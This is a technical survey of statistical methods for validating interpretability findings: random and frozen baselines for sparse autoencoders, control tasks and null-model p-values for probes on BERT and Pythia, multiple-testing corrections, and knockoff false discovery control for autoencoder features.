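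In the trained model, the unstable features resembled those that Heap and colleagues found in random networks. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions of unstable features and 32% of descriptions of stable ones. Unstable features can still be meaningful. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs covered much the same region of activation space, but each autoencoder divided it up differently.

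### Recovering features from artificial data

Nobody knows a real network's true features, so we can't check an autoencoder's features against them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, began with artificial data whose true features were known. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each sample from about 20 of them. The autoencoders were set to match, with 3,200 features and 20 active at a time.

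In one version, all directions were equally common. Three of the four autoencoder types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of them, BatchTopK, had features that matched only three of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. TopK keeps exactly the same number of features active in every sample, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch. Korznikov and colleagues think the stricter rule allows fewer alternative solutions.

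In the other version, some directions were about 20,000 times as common as others. All four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost exclusively the most common ones.

These low percentages weight every direction equally, however rare. With the frequencies used in the experiment, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. An autoencoder that recovers 8% of the directions may therefore have found the ones responsible for more than half of the activations. The version with equal frequencies is stronger evidence that good reconstruction does not require the right features, because the autoencoders could not rely on a few common directions.

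### Frozen parts in place of learned ones

Korznikov and colleagues then turned to real activations, mainly from layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B. An autoencoder's encoder determines which inputs activate a feature, and its decoder holds the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. They trained three restricted autoencoders alongside ordinary ones:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, while the encoder learns.
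- The frozen encoder responds to random directions in the activations, while its thresholds and the decoder learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

They measured three things besides description quality. Explained variance measures reconstruction quality. Probing tests how well a simple classifier can detect a concept using the one or five features that best distinguish texts with the concept from texts without it. Causal editing swaps feature values between two inputs, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo", to change one fact without changing others. The model might then give Japan as the country Paris is in but still give French as its language.

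| BatchTopK autoencoder, 160 active features | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Score without any useful information | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | about 0.50 |

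According to the paper's summary, the baselines match trained autoencoders, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. The 0.69 and 0.73 come from different baselines. The frozen decoder did best on probing but poorly on editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did the reverse. No single baseline in the table matches the trained autoencoder on every test. Picking the best of several baselines for each test inflates the baselines' results, much as picking the best of many concepts inflates a neuron's score.

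Subtracting chance accuracy also changes the comparison. For five-feature probing, the best baseline is only 6% below the trained autoencoder in raw accuracy, but it achieves 85% of the autoencoder's improvement over guessing. The soft-frozen decoder achieves 64% of it.

The causal editing score averages how often the targeted fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. An edit with no effect would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of about 0.5. Consistent with this, one baseline on Llama 3 8B scored 0.485 on causal editing even though it explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.50 on probing. In Llama and in layer 19 of Gemma, fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The baselines came close to these scores mainly because none of the autoencoders could edit facts well.

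Korznikov and colleagues tested whether fully trained autoencoders beat each baseline, with three training runs of each. The advantage was significant in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for one-feature probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. If there were no differences, about 1.5 of 30 tests would be significant at the 5% level. With only three runs, a non-significant result is weak evidence that two autoencoders are equally good.

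Noise in the tests makes small gaps hard to interpret. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the same kinds of test five times on one fixed autoencoder for the same layer of Gemma. For a difference between two single scores to be reliable, it had to be at least 0.035 for one-feature probing, 0.012 for five-feature probing and 0.016 for description quality. The frozen decoder's deficit of 0.029 on one-feature probing could therefore be noise, but its deficit of 0.052 on five-feature probing is too large. A version of the probing test with 113 datasets instead of five can detect differences as small as 0.004 with one feature, so it would be a better choice for repeating the comparison.

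### How much of a frozen baseline is trained

Descriptions of features from the soft-frozen autoencoder averaged 0.88 on a balanced detection test, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. A description score depends only on which texts activate a feature, which the encoder determines, and both autoencoders have fully trained encoders. The similar scores therefore show that learned decoder directions matter little for this test, not that random features are easy to describe.

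The frozen encoder is the right control for that claim. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Some of these have plausible descriptions of fairly general concepts, so random directions in a trained network's activations do produce some describable features, though at a far lower rate than a trained encoder.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of any particular true direction falling within reach of one of the 73,728 random starting directions is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The decoder is therefore extremely unlikely to be able to match a given true direction exactly. It can still move partway toward it. A direction of length 1 that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting value can be written as

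0.8 × (random start) + 0.6 × (learned direction at right angles to it)

Its cosine similarity with the learned direction is 0.6. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the similarity between random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so 0.6 is nearly 29 standard deviations above chance.

The learned part seems to matter. When the researchers tightened the limit, performance moved toward that of the fully frozen decoder:

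| Minimum similarity to the random start | Largest possible learned part | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen decoder) | 0 | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |

A small learned part was enough for most of the gain in causal editing, where the score rose from 0.554 to 0.681 at the strictest limit. The last row is only an approximate endpoint, because its random directions have the same overall spread as real activations, while the soft-frozen ones start out uniformly random. With uniformly random directions, the frozen decoder explained only 43% of the variance but scored about the same on editing, at 0.562. On probing, contrary to the trend, the fully frozen decoder did better than all the soft-frozen ones.

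Korznikov and colleagues, however, found that after 5% of training, most of an ordinary autoencoder's decoder directions were still close to their random starting values. Its explained variance was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end of training. High explained variance is therefore poor evidence that the final directions are correct, which agrees with the results on artificial data.

### An autoencoder without any training

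Paulo and colleagues used a stricter null model. They built an untrained autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B from 131,072 random directions, using the same directions for the encoder and decoder and keeping the 50 most active features on each token. Its median fuzzing score was 0.55, compared with 0.76 for a trained autoencoder and 0.51 for random descriptions. Only a quarter of its features scored above 0.59 on detection.

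This looks worse than the frozen encoder, although in both cases random directions determine which inputs activate a feature. The studies used different models and test texts, which could explain the difference. The frozen encoder also learns a threshold for each feature. A higher threshold would make a feature active only on the inputs that best match its random direction, and those inputs may have more in common.

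Paulo and colleagues also used the random autoencoder as a control when scoring descriptions of a feature's effect on the model's output. Some features are easier to describe this way. For example, one feature makes Gemma produce words about reputation, but its description based on activating texts scored only 0.6 on detection. To score a description of a feature's effect, they let the model continue 30 prompts with and without the feature amplified. A judge model estimated how likely the description was, given each continuation. The score is the average increase in the description's log probability when the feature is amplified.

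Very strong amplification can make any feature look easy to describe, because the model may produce the same words every time. The researchers therefore adjusted the amplification so that every feature changed the model's predictions by the same amount. The effects of trained features were then clearly easier to describe than those of random features, especially when the change was large. The effects of random features remained uninterpretable even in late layers, where the effects of trained features were easiest to describe. Features with low fuzzing scores scored slightly higher on this test, so somewhat different features do well on the two tests.

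*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) also looks at effects on the model. The researchers trained autoencoders on four layers of two Pythia models and linked each feature to the next token most overrepresented when the feature was active. A feature passed if that token was more than four times as common as usual. All 16 artificial features, including random directions and scrambled copies of real features, failed.

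The researchers then removed each of the 150 most strongly linked features per layer and checked whether the model became worse at predicting the linked token in particular. This happened for 45% of the features they could evaluate, compared with 0.5% of controls with similar activity. The share ranged from 24% in layer 4 of the smaller model to 58% in layer 16 of the larger one. The links therefore predict token-specific effects far better than chance, but more than half of the features that passed the first test showed no such effect in the second. Some of these may have effects too small to detect.

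## BERT probes tested against reinitialized copies

Heap and colleagues compared the average scores of trained and random networks. Labeling a single layer or head requires a p-value for that component, and therefore more random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes such a test and applies it to probes, one of the oldest ways of labeling parts of a language model.

### What a probe measures

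A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property of the text from a layer's activations. To probe for parts of speech, they run sentences through the model, record the layer's activations for each word, and pair them with known tags such as "noun" or "verb". They then train the probe on these pairs without changing the model. For each tag, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, and it picks the tag with the highest sum. If the probe tags new sentences accurately, researchers give the layer a label such as "encodes parts of speech".

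Probes can also label smaller components, such as attention heads. *The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) trains a linear probe on each head's output to find "truthful heads", whose output indicates whether an answer fits the supplied context.

High probe accuracy does not show that the model learned the property. The probe may itself have learned the task, using the activations only to identify each word. The property may also be easy to predict from the words before any layer has processed them.

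### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags at random, so that "walk" might count as a preposition wherever it appears. A probe can predict these tags only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. These are their results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

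| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on real tags, but the largest can memorize almost any tagging, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about the layer.

Hewitt and Liang also probed a network that passed ELMo's word vectors through untrained layers. A linear probe reached 96.3% accuracy on it, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. The gap was larger on random tags, where the probe reached 75.7% on the untrained network and 65.2% on the second layer. This suggests that words are harder to identify from the second layer, and Hewitt and Liang conclude that a probe on that layer must rely more on something the model learned about grammar.

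*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes control tasks because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same tag in a control task, so the best strategy is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially with a random model. Accuracy on a control task therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, as the difference between 75.7% and 65.2% also shows. Researchers still use control tasks, for example in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025).

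Random labels are a weaker control if they have no connection to the words. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) trained probes to predict the final answer of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 from its activations. The best type of probe was right 88% of the time, while the same type trained on random labels did no better than chance. The paper concludes that its probes read out information instead of computing the answer themselves. But if each question got its own random label, even a probe capable of solving the questions would do no better than chance after training on those labels.

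### A p-value from random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* changes the network instead of the labels. The researcher trains a probe on the real network and records its score, then repeats the whole procedure on B randomized copies. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If a layer's probe is right 80% of the time and three of 100 randomly reinitialized copies do at least as well, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. With 100 copies, a layer passes at the 5% level only if at most four of them match or beat its probe.

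The added 1 counts the real network. If training made no difference to the score, the real network would be like one more random copy, and its score would be equally likely to take any of the 101 ranks. It would rank first by chance 1 time in 101, so the p-value can never be zero.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show what happens without the added 1. With 20 random draws, a nominal 5% test would call a result significant if at most one draw matched it, which happens by chance 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. The error is worse with many tests. In their example of 30,000 genes with 1,000 random draws each, about 30 genes will exceed all their draws even if no gene has any effect, and their p-values of zero will pass any threshold. With 1,000 attention heads and 100 random networks, the same mistake would produce about ten zeros.

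The formula also works with shuffled labels. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model to predict which prompts would derail its responses. From layer 16 onward, the probe beat all 200 label shuffles, so p was 1/201, or 0.005. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) peaked at 0.87. The same kind of probe reached 0.72 on a 1-billion-parameter model whose responses never derailed, because the prompts that derail the larger model tend to be more ambiguous. The activations are therefore related to the outcome, as the shuffles show, but the small model's result indicates that much of this relationship comes from the prompts.

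### Sentiment, parts of speech and place names

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three experiments, each with 100 random networks. In the sentiment experiment, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over all the tokens of a text and trained a linear probe on each layer to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They used 1,000 sentences, training on nine-tenths of them and testing on the rest, and did this ten times. The probes on every layer beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than probes on the reinitialized copies. The later layers came closer to significance than the early ones.

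The second experiment tested parts of speech, with one probe per layer and 500 sentences. The probes did well throughout the network compared with always guessing the most common tag, but only those in the middle layers passed when compared with the reinitialized copies, and by much smaller margins.

For the third, the researchers gave Pythia-160M the names of places around the world and trained probes to predict latitude and longitude. For comparison, they randomized the layers but kept the trained token embeddings. They scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in coordinates that a probe accounts for. Probes on the embeddings alone scored about 0.45, and passing the embeddings through random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained model's last layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

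That figure is the difference in R² divided by the standard deviation of the random networks' scores, so it can be large when the difference itself is small. If the standard deviation were 0.002, 25 standard deviations would be 0.05. The trained last layer would then score 0.43, above the random networks' 0.38 but below the raw embeddings' 0.45. The paper concludes that the model learns to encode space beyond what the embeddings contain. Beating the random layers is not enough to show this, because a trained layer could also beat them by preserving more of the embeddings' information.

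### Why a layer can contain information and still fail

A reinitialized BERT can do well on the sentiment task because, like Heap and colleagues' random networks, it still gives every word its own vector. Suppose that word v makes up a share f(v) of a text and has the random vector e(v). The average of the text's word vectors is the sum of f(v) × e(v), and a linear probe with weights w computes

w · average = sum over words of f(v) × (w · e(v))

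Training the probe therefore gives each word a number, w · e(v). BERT-base has 768 dimensions, so the probe can choose these numbers freely for up to 768 words. It can give "wonderful" a positive number and "awful" a negative one, even though the network has learned nothing about either word. Random layers distort the vectors but keep enough information for the probe to use.

A layer that fails the test may therefore contain a lot of information about sentiment. Failing means only that the information is no easier to read than in a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about parts of speech, since much of the information about them is available from the embeddings and survives the random layers. The paper recommends measuring how much the trained network adds to the random one.

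*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) supports this reading. It proves that a standard left-to-right language model with random weights gives different activations at the last token for any two different texts, with probability one, and that training preserves this property. Random layers in such a model therefore lose no information about the text, and a powerful enough probe could in principle recover anything that the text determines. The proof does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions, or activations averaged over tokens. It also does not show how easily a linear probe could read the information.

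The meaning of a pass depends on which parts of the model are randomized. The BERT experiments reinitialized the whole model, so a layer could pass because of trained embeddings alone. Trained embeddings tend to place "superb" near "wonderful", which helps a probe classify a word missing from its training data, while random embeddings do not. The Pythia experiment kept the trained embeddings, so a layer could pass only because of the trained layers. The embedding layer itself cannot pass this test because all 100 random networks share it with the real one and get the same score. Its p-value is therefore 101/101, or 1, despite an R² of 0.45.

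Larger models add more to their embeddings. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, probed two larger models on place names and also tested GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors based on which words tend to occur together.

| Input to the probe | R² for latitude | R² for longitude |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe vectors, averaged over the name | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Pythia-2.8B embeddings, averaged over the name | 0.52 | 0.60 |
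| Pythia-2.8B, best layer on validation data | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B embeddings, averaged over the name | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Llama-2-7B, best layer on validation data | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Average coordinates of the correct country | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The layers of Llama-2-7B raise R² by about 0.3, but a predictor that knew only the country could score even higher (last row). Within countries, the correlation between Llama's predictions and the real positions was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training data, the predictions for that continent were worse than guessing its average position. These layers have learned something about places, but the label "encodes a map of the world" is too strong.

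### How many random networks a test needs

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that such tests take little compute, because they require no retraining of the model and 20 random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05. That is true for one layer, but a study that labels every head needs far more compute. With B random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.0099 for 100 networks. A Bonferroni correction for 1,000 heads lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.00005, so B has to be at least 19,999. With one probe per head in each network, the study would have to train about 20 million probes.

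The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure helps only if many heads pass. With 100 networks and a target false discovery rate of 5%, it would accept either no heads or at least 199.

Even 19,999 random networks is a bare minimum, because a head passes only if none of them matches it. A head whose true p-value is exactly 0.00005 would pass just 37% of the time. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions*, a study of protein structures, gives a formula for the precision of such estimates. Estimating a p-value near 0.05 with a standard error of 0.005 takes about 1,900 random draws. With 100 draws, the standard error is about 0.02.

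Pooling reduces the computation needed. The researcher combines the null scores of all 1,000 heads into one set of 100,000 and compares each head with that set instead of only with its own 100 scores. The smallest possible p-value is then about 0.00001. *A Comparison of Two Classes of Methods for Estimating False Discovery Rates* calls this a popular approach in genetics.

Pooling assumes that all heads would have the same distribution of scores in a random network. Suppose the 1,000 heads are in 25 layers of 40 heads each, and that probes on random networks average 70% accuracy in one layer and 60% in the others, with a standard deviation of 2 points within each layer. The top 5% of the pooled scores begins at about 64.6%. If training has added nothing, nearly all 40 heads in the unusual layer will pass, along with about ten of the other 960. The overall false positive rate is 5%, as intended,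 but four-fifths of the false labels are in one layer and could look like a discovery about that layer. The test is too strict in the other layers, where only about 1% of heads pass.

The 100,000 scores are also not independent, since heads in the same random network share inputs and earlier layers, so one unusual network could produce most of the highest scores.

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* makes a similar assumption when it compares each neuron's score for a concept with the other neurons' scores, which it treats as independent draws from one distribution. When labels are shuffled, components with a real effect can also distort the pooled null. *Detecting differentially expressed genes for syndromes* therefore pools only genes whose initial p-value is at least 0.1.

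Another option is to record only the highest head score in each random network and compare every real head with these maxima. This controls the same error rate as Bonferroni because, as *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains for brain images, at least one false positive occurs exactly when the maximum exceeds the threshold. It also allows for dependence between components. But a head in a low-scoring layer must score higher than the best random head in the whole network, so scores need to be on a comparable scale, for instance after subtracting each layer's average null score.

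| Comparison for 1,000 heads at the 5% level | Fewest random networks | Main assumption or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each head with its own null scores, Bonferroni | 19,999 | Millions of probes |
| Pooled within layers of 40 heads, Bonferroni | 500 | Heads in a layer have the same null distribution |
| Pooled over all heads, Bonferroni | 20 | All heads have the same null distribution |
| Each head with the highest null score per network | 19 | Low-scoring layers are at a disadvantage |

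In practice, researchers would want more networks than these minimums. *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging* describes how to estimate small p-values from few draws by fitting a curve to the highest null scores and extending it. These estimates depend on the curve's shape where there are no data.

### Errors that a null model cannot repair

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail:

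| Failure | What goes wrong | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The finding depends on the sample or random seed, or on uncorrected multiple tests | More data, repeated runs, statistical corrections |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen type fits poorly | A different type of explanation |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | More informative experiments, or a narrower set of allowed explanations |
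| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researcher measures one thing and claims another, such as "the network computes sentiment" after showing only that a probe can read it | Null models, for much of the problem |

A null model cannot correct for a poorly chosen probe. In *Reasoning Theater*, linear probes predicted DeepSeek-R1's answers only 32% of the time, while probes that could combine information from many tokens reached 88%. Comparing the linear probes with probes trained on random networks would not have shown that a linear probe was the wrong choice.

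In the paper, non-identifiability is the deepest of the four problems. The example is a tiny network with two parts, A and B, that both copy the input. The output is 1 if either part is 1. Removing either part alone changes nothing, because the other is enough. The explanations "A produces the output" and "B produces the output" therefore fit equally well, and both could easily outperform a random-network baseline. Only a different experiment, such as forcing A to 1 when the input is 0, shows that the output depends on both.

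Null models can show that training made a property easier to decode, but not whether the model uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a parallel from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from many brain areas but only some of those signals predict how people categorize it. The paper recommends testing whether information is used by removing or changing it, as ablation does for a head.

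## False discovery control for autoencoder features

Researchers often search a sparse autoencoder for features related to a label, such as whether a film review is positive. They score every feature, for instance by how much its average activation differs between positive and negative reviews, and report the features with the highest scores. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) gives an example in which 100 of 10,000 features are related to the label. If an uncorrected test at the 5% level detects all 100, it also selects about 495 unrelated features, so about 83% of the selected features are false discoveries.

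Scoring the features jointly in one regression does not remove the risk of false discoveries. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) ranks features by their coefficients in a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which sets many coefficients to exactly zero. Because these coefficients are biased and depend on how many features the model includes, the researchers fit the model several times, with 16 to 256 features, and use each feature's median rank. This makes the ranking more stable but does not estimate how many of the top features are there by chance.

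The Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee may not hold for autoencoder features, because they depend on each other in complicated ways. The model-X knockoffs method uses artificial copies of the features to deal with this dependence.

### How knockoffs work

The method has four steps:

1. Build an artificial copy of every feature without looking at the labels. The copies must have the same joint distribution as the originals, so that exchanging any features with their copies leaves the statistical pattern of the whole table unchanged.
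2. Fit one model that predicts the label from the originals and copies together.
3. For each feature, compute W, the importance of the original minus the importance of its copy. In a regression, importance can be the absolute size of the coefficient.
4. Find the smallest threshold t for which the ratio below is at most q, the target false discovery rate, and select every feature with W ≥ t.

ratio = (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t)

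A feature that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to score below its copy as above it, so its W is equally likely to be negative or positive. The number of features with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many useless features have W at or above t. The added 1 makes the estimate slightly conservative.

Shuffled features would be too weak a control. A feature for exclamation marks may add no information about sentiment beyond what a feature for praise provides, but the two are correlated, so the model may give exclamation marks some weight. A proper copy of the exclamation-mark feature keeps that correlation, which shuffling would destroy, so it allows a fair comparison with the real feature.

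This example uses made-up results for 40 features and a target of q = 0.1.

| Threshold t | Features with W ≥ t | Features with W ≤ −t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 0 | 1/10 = 0.10 |
| 0.40 | 14 | 1 | 2/14 = 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 20 | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 24 | 3 | 4/24 = 0.17 |

The smallest threshold that meets the target is 0.30, so the method selects 20 features, even though the ratio is too high at 0.40.

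At q = 0.1, the method selects either no features or at least ten, because the numerator of the ratio is never less than 1 and the denominator must therefore be at least 10. If exactly nine features were related to the label and all nine had very high W values, the ratio for those nine would be 1/9, or about 0.11, so the method could not select them alone.

### The 129 selected features

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* applies knockoffs to Pythia-70M, using an autoencoder with 32,768 features for layer 3. The label is whether each of 4,096 sentences from film reviews is positive or negative. Making the knockoff copies requires estimating how all the features vary together, and this estimate is unreliable when there are more features than sentences, so the paper keeps only the 512 features with the highest average activation. The selection doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't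 favor features related to sentiment. But it leaves out 98% of the features, including any that respond strongly to only a few rare words of praise.

The study made the copies by combining the real activations with normally distributed noise, preserving the features' means and approximately preserving their covariances. It then fitted a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to all 1,024 columns. W ranged from −0.445 to 1.553. At q = 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower, since 12/129 is 0.093 and 13/129 is just over 0.1.

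The study concludes that about 25% of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and 75% do not. The 75% figure doesn't follow, because the method limits false findings but not the number of related features it misses. The results suggest that it missed some. W was positive for 332 features and zero or negative for 180. Unrelated features should have a positive W about as often as a negative one, so they can account for only about 180 of the 332. That leaves roughly 150 related features, more than the 129 selected.

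A negative W is no evidence that a feature is misleading, because useless features produce negative values by chance, and the method uses those values to estimate its errors. The study nevertheless describes the features with the most negative W values as actively misleading.

The selected features had an average W of 0.363, which is 5.4 times the average absolute value for the rest. This gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because selecting the highest values creates part of it. Even if all 512 values were random draws from a normal distribution centered on zero, the top 129 would average about twice the absolute size of the others.

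The study's other result is a classification accuracy of 77.4%, compared with 50% for guessing, but this was measured on the same sentences used to fit the model. An unpenalized linear classifier given 1,024 columns of noise would fit about 72% of 4,096 random labels. The paper's text gives 77.4% as the accuracy of the model with all 1,024 columns, while a figure caption gives it as the accuracy of a model with only the 129 selected features, for which noise would give about 57%. Measuring accuracy on new sentences would avoid this inflation from fitting noise.

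### What a 10% false discovery rate guarantees

The false discovery rate is the average share of false features over many repetitions of the whole analysis with new sentences and new copies. The share in any one list can be higher or lower, so the guarantee does not support the paper's suggestion that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 features are false positives.

Suppose that ten teams repeat the analysis. Nine select no false features, and the tenth selects only false ones. The average proportion of false features is 10%, which is within the guaranteed limit, but the tenth team's list is worthless and the team cannot tell this from the procedure. More generally, an average of at most 10% allows more than half of the list to be false in up to 20% of repetitions. Large differences between repetitions are more likely when features overlap, because an accidental pattern in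 the sentences can lead the procedure to select many similar features at once.

Controlling the false discovery exceedance instead limits the probability that the share of false findings is above a chosen value. Carlson shows that if the probability of having more than 10% false findings is at most 5%, the false discovery rate is at most 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 100%, or 14.5%. But a false discovery rate of 10% gives no comparable assurance about the share in any single list.

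The copies are also random, so a second set could change which features are selected, even with the same sentences. The study reports a single random seed. Repeating the procedure with new copies would show which of the 129 features depend on the random draw.

Vu, Nguyen and Thai (2022) ran knockoffs 50 times for this reason in *NeuCEPT*, which used the method to select neurons in image networks three years before the autoencoder study. Their response variable was the network's output for a class instead of a human label, so they were looking for neurons related to what the network predicts. They set a target precision (1 minus the false discovery rate) of 0.9 to 0.98 for a small network that classifies handwritten digits, and 0.4 to 0.8 for a larger network that separates animals from objects. A target of 0.4 allows 60% of the selected neurons to be false on average, so a "precision guarantee"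 is hard to interpret unless the target is given.

A strict target also rules out short lists of neurons. At a precision of 0.98, q is 0.02, and each run has to select at least 50 neurons or none. Vu and colleagues then used only the top ten neurons in some of their analyses of the digit network. Those ten may well be more reliable than the rest, but the guarantee applies only to the full list.

### Sparse activations and near-duplicate features

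The guarantee requires no assumptions about how the label depends on the features, but it requires copies with the right joint distribution. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* states that its approach does not assume normality, yet it builds the copies from a normal model. Autoencoder features are far from normal. One selected feature is active on only 5.2% of the sentences and zero on the rest. A normal distribution with the same mean and at least the same spread would be negative more than 40% of the time, while a typical autoencoder feature is never negative. Such a feature and its copy would have visibly different histograms, so swapping them would change the joint distribution.

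It is unclear how much harm this does. Vu and colleagues cite experiments by the method's inventors in which a rough estimate of the covariance rarely pushed the false discovery rate above its target, although the method found about 20% fewer of the related variables. Those experiments concern errors in the covariance, so they don't cover a copy that matches the covariance but gets the shape of the distribution wrong.

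Researchers could test the copies by shuffling the labels and rerunning the whole procedure. No feature is then related to the label, so every selection is false. At q = 0.1, the method should therefore select nothing in at least 90% of the shuffles. A harder test would generate artificial labels from a few known features and count how many other features the method selects.

The method can miss features that have near-duplicates. If two features respond to the same words, the regression can divide the weight between them. A feature that would have a W of 0.30 alone would pass the threshold of 0.158, but two duplicates with 0.15 each would both fail. Exact duplicates don't count as related under the method's definition, which requires a feature to add information once all the others are known. Each duplicate makes the other redundant, although removing both would lose the information.

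Duplicates can also weaken the test for every other feature. The autoencoder study used equi-correlated copies. *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (Liao, Shi and Xie, 2026) uses the same construction to select input variables instead of internal features. For features scaled to unit variance, the correlation between each original and its copy is 1 − s, where s is the same for all features and cannot exceed twice the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix. If a single pair of features has a correlation of 0.99, the smallest eigenvalue is at most 0.01 and s is at most 0.02. Every feature in the table then has a correlation of at least 0.98 with its copy, so originals and copies are nearly interchangeable in the model and W is mostly noise.

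High correlation between neurons makes the method miss related features without making it select more false ones. The usual remedy, which Vu and colleagues adapt, is to group highly correlated neurons and test one representative per group. A positive result then applies to the group, so a researcher needs further evidence to label a particular neuron.

### Descriptions and causal roles

Even with perfect copies, knockoffs control errors only for the claim that a feature helps predict the label when the other 511 features are known. The 129 features have no written descriptions, and a feature can be related to sentiment even if its description is wrong. The feature labeled as cryptography, described earlier, was strongly associated with GPT-2's failures for reasons unrelated to cryptography.

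The method also doesn't test whether the model uses a feature. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which two features always have the same value, but the model's output depends only on the second. Any score based on activations and outputs is the same for both, even though changing the first has no effect. The paper also proves a more general result about interventions that move activations in directions that never vary in the observed texts. For a broad class of possible models, the observations are compatible with such an intervention having an effect of any size and either sign.

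The researchers also tested how often this matters in practice, on 11 tasks and four models from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. One of their feature selection methods used importance tests with a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, so its lists had already been through false discovery control. When Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak", it gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature ranked first for this task barely changed that probability, while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it only illustrates the problem.

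For their main comparison, they predicted whether removing each of many features would raise or lower the probability of the right answer. They made one set of predictions with a linear probe fitted to activations and outputs, and another with the gradient. The gradient measures how the output responds to a very small change in the activations, and computing it takes one backward pass through the model per text.

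| Model | Gradient predicts the right direction | Probe predicts the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe does worse than a coin flip partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe uses only the last token, and many features are never active there, so it predicts no effect even when removing the feature at earlier tokens changes the answer. The gradient also became unreliable for most features when the researchers amplified them to five times their largest observed activation.

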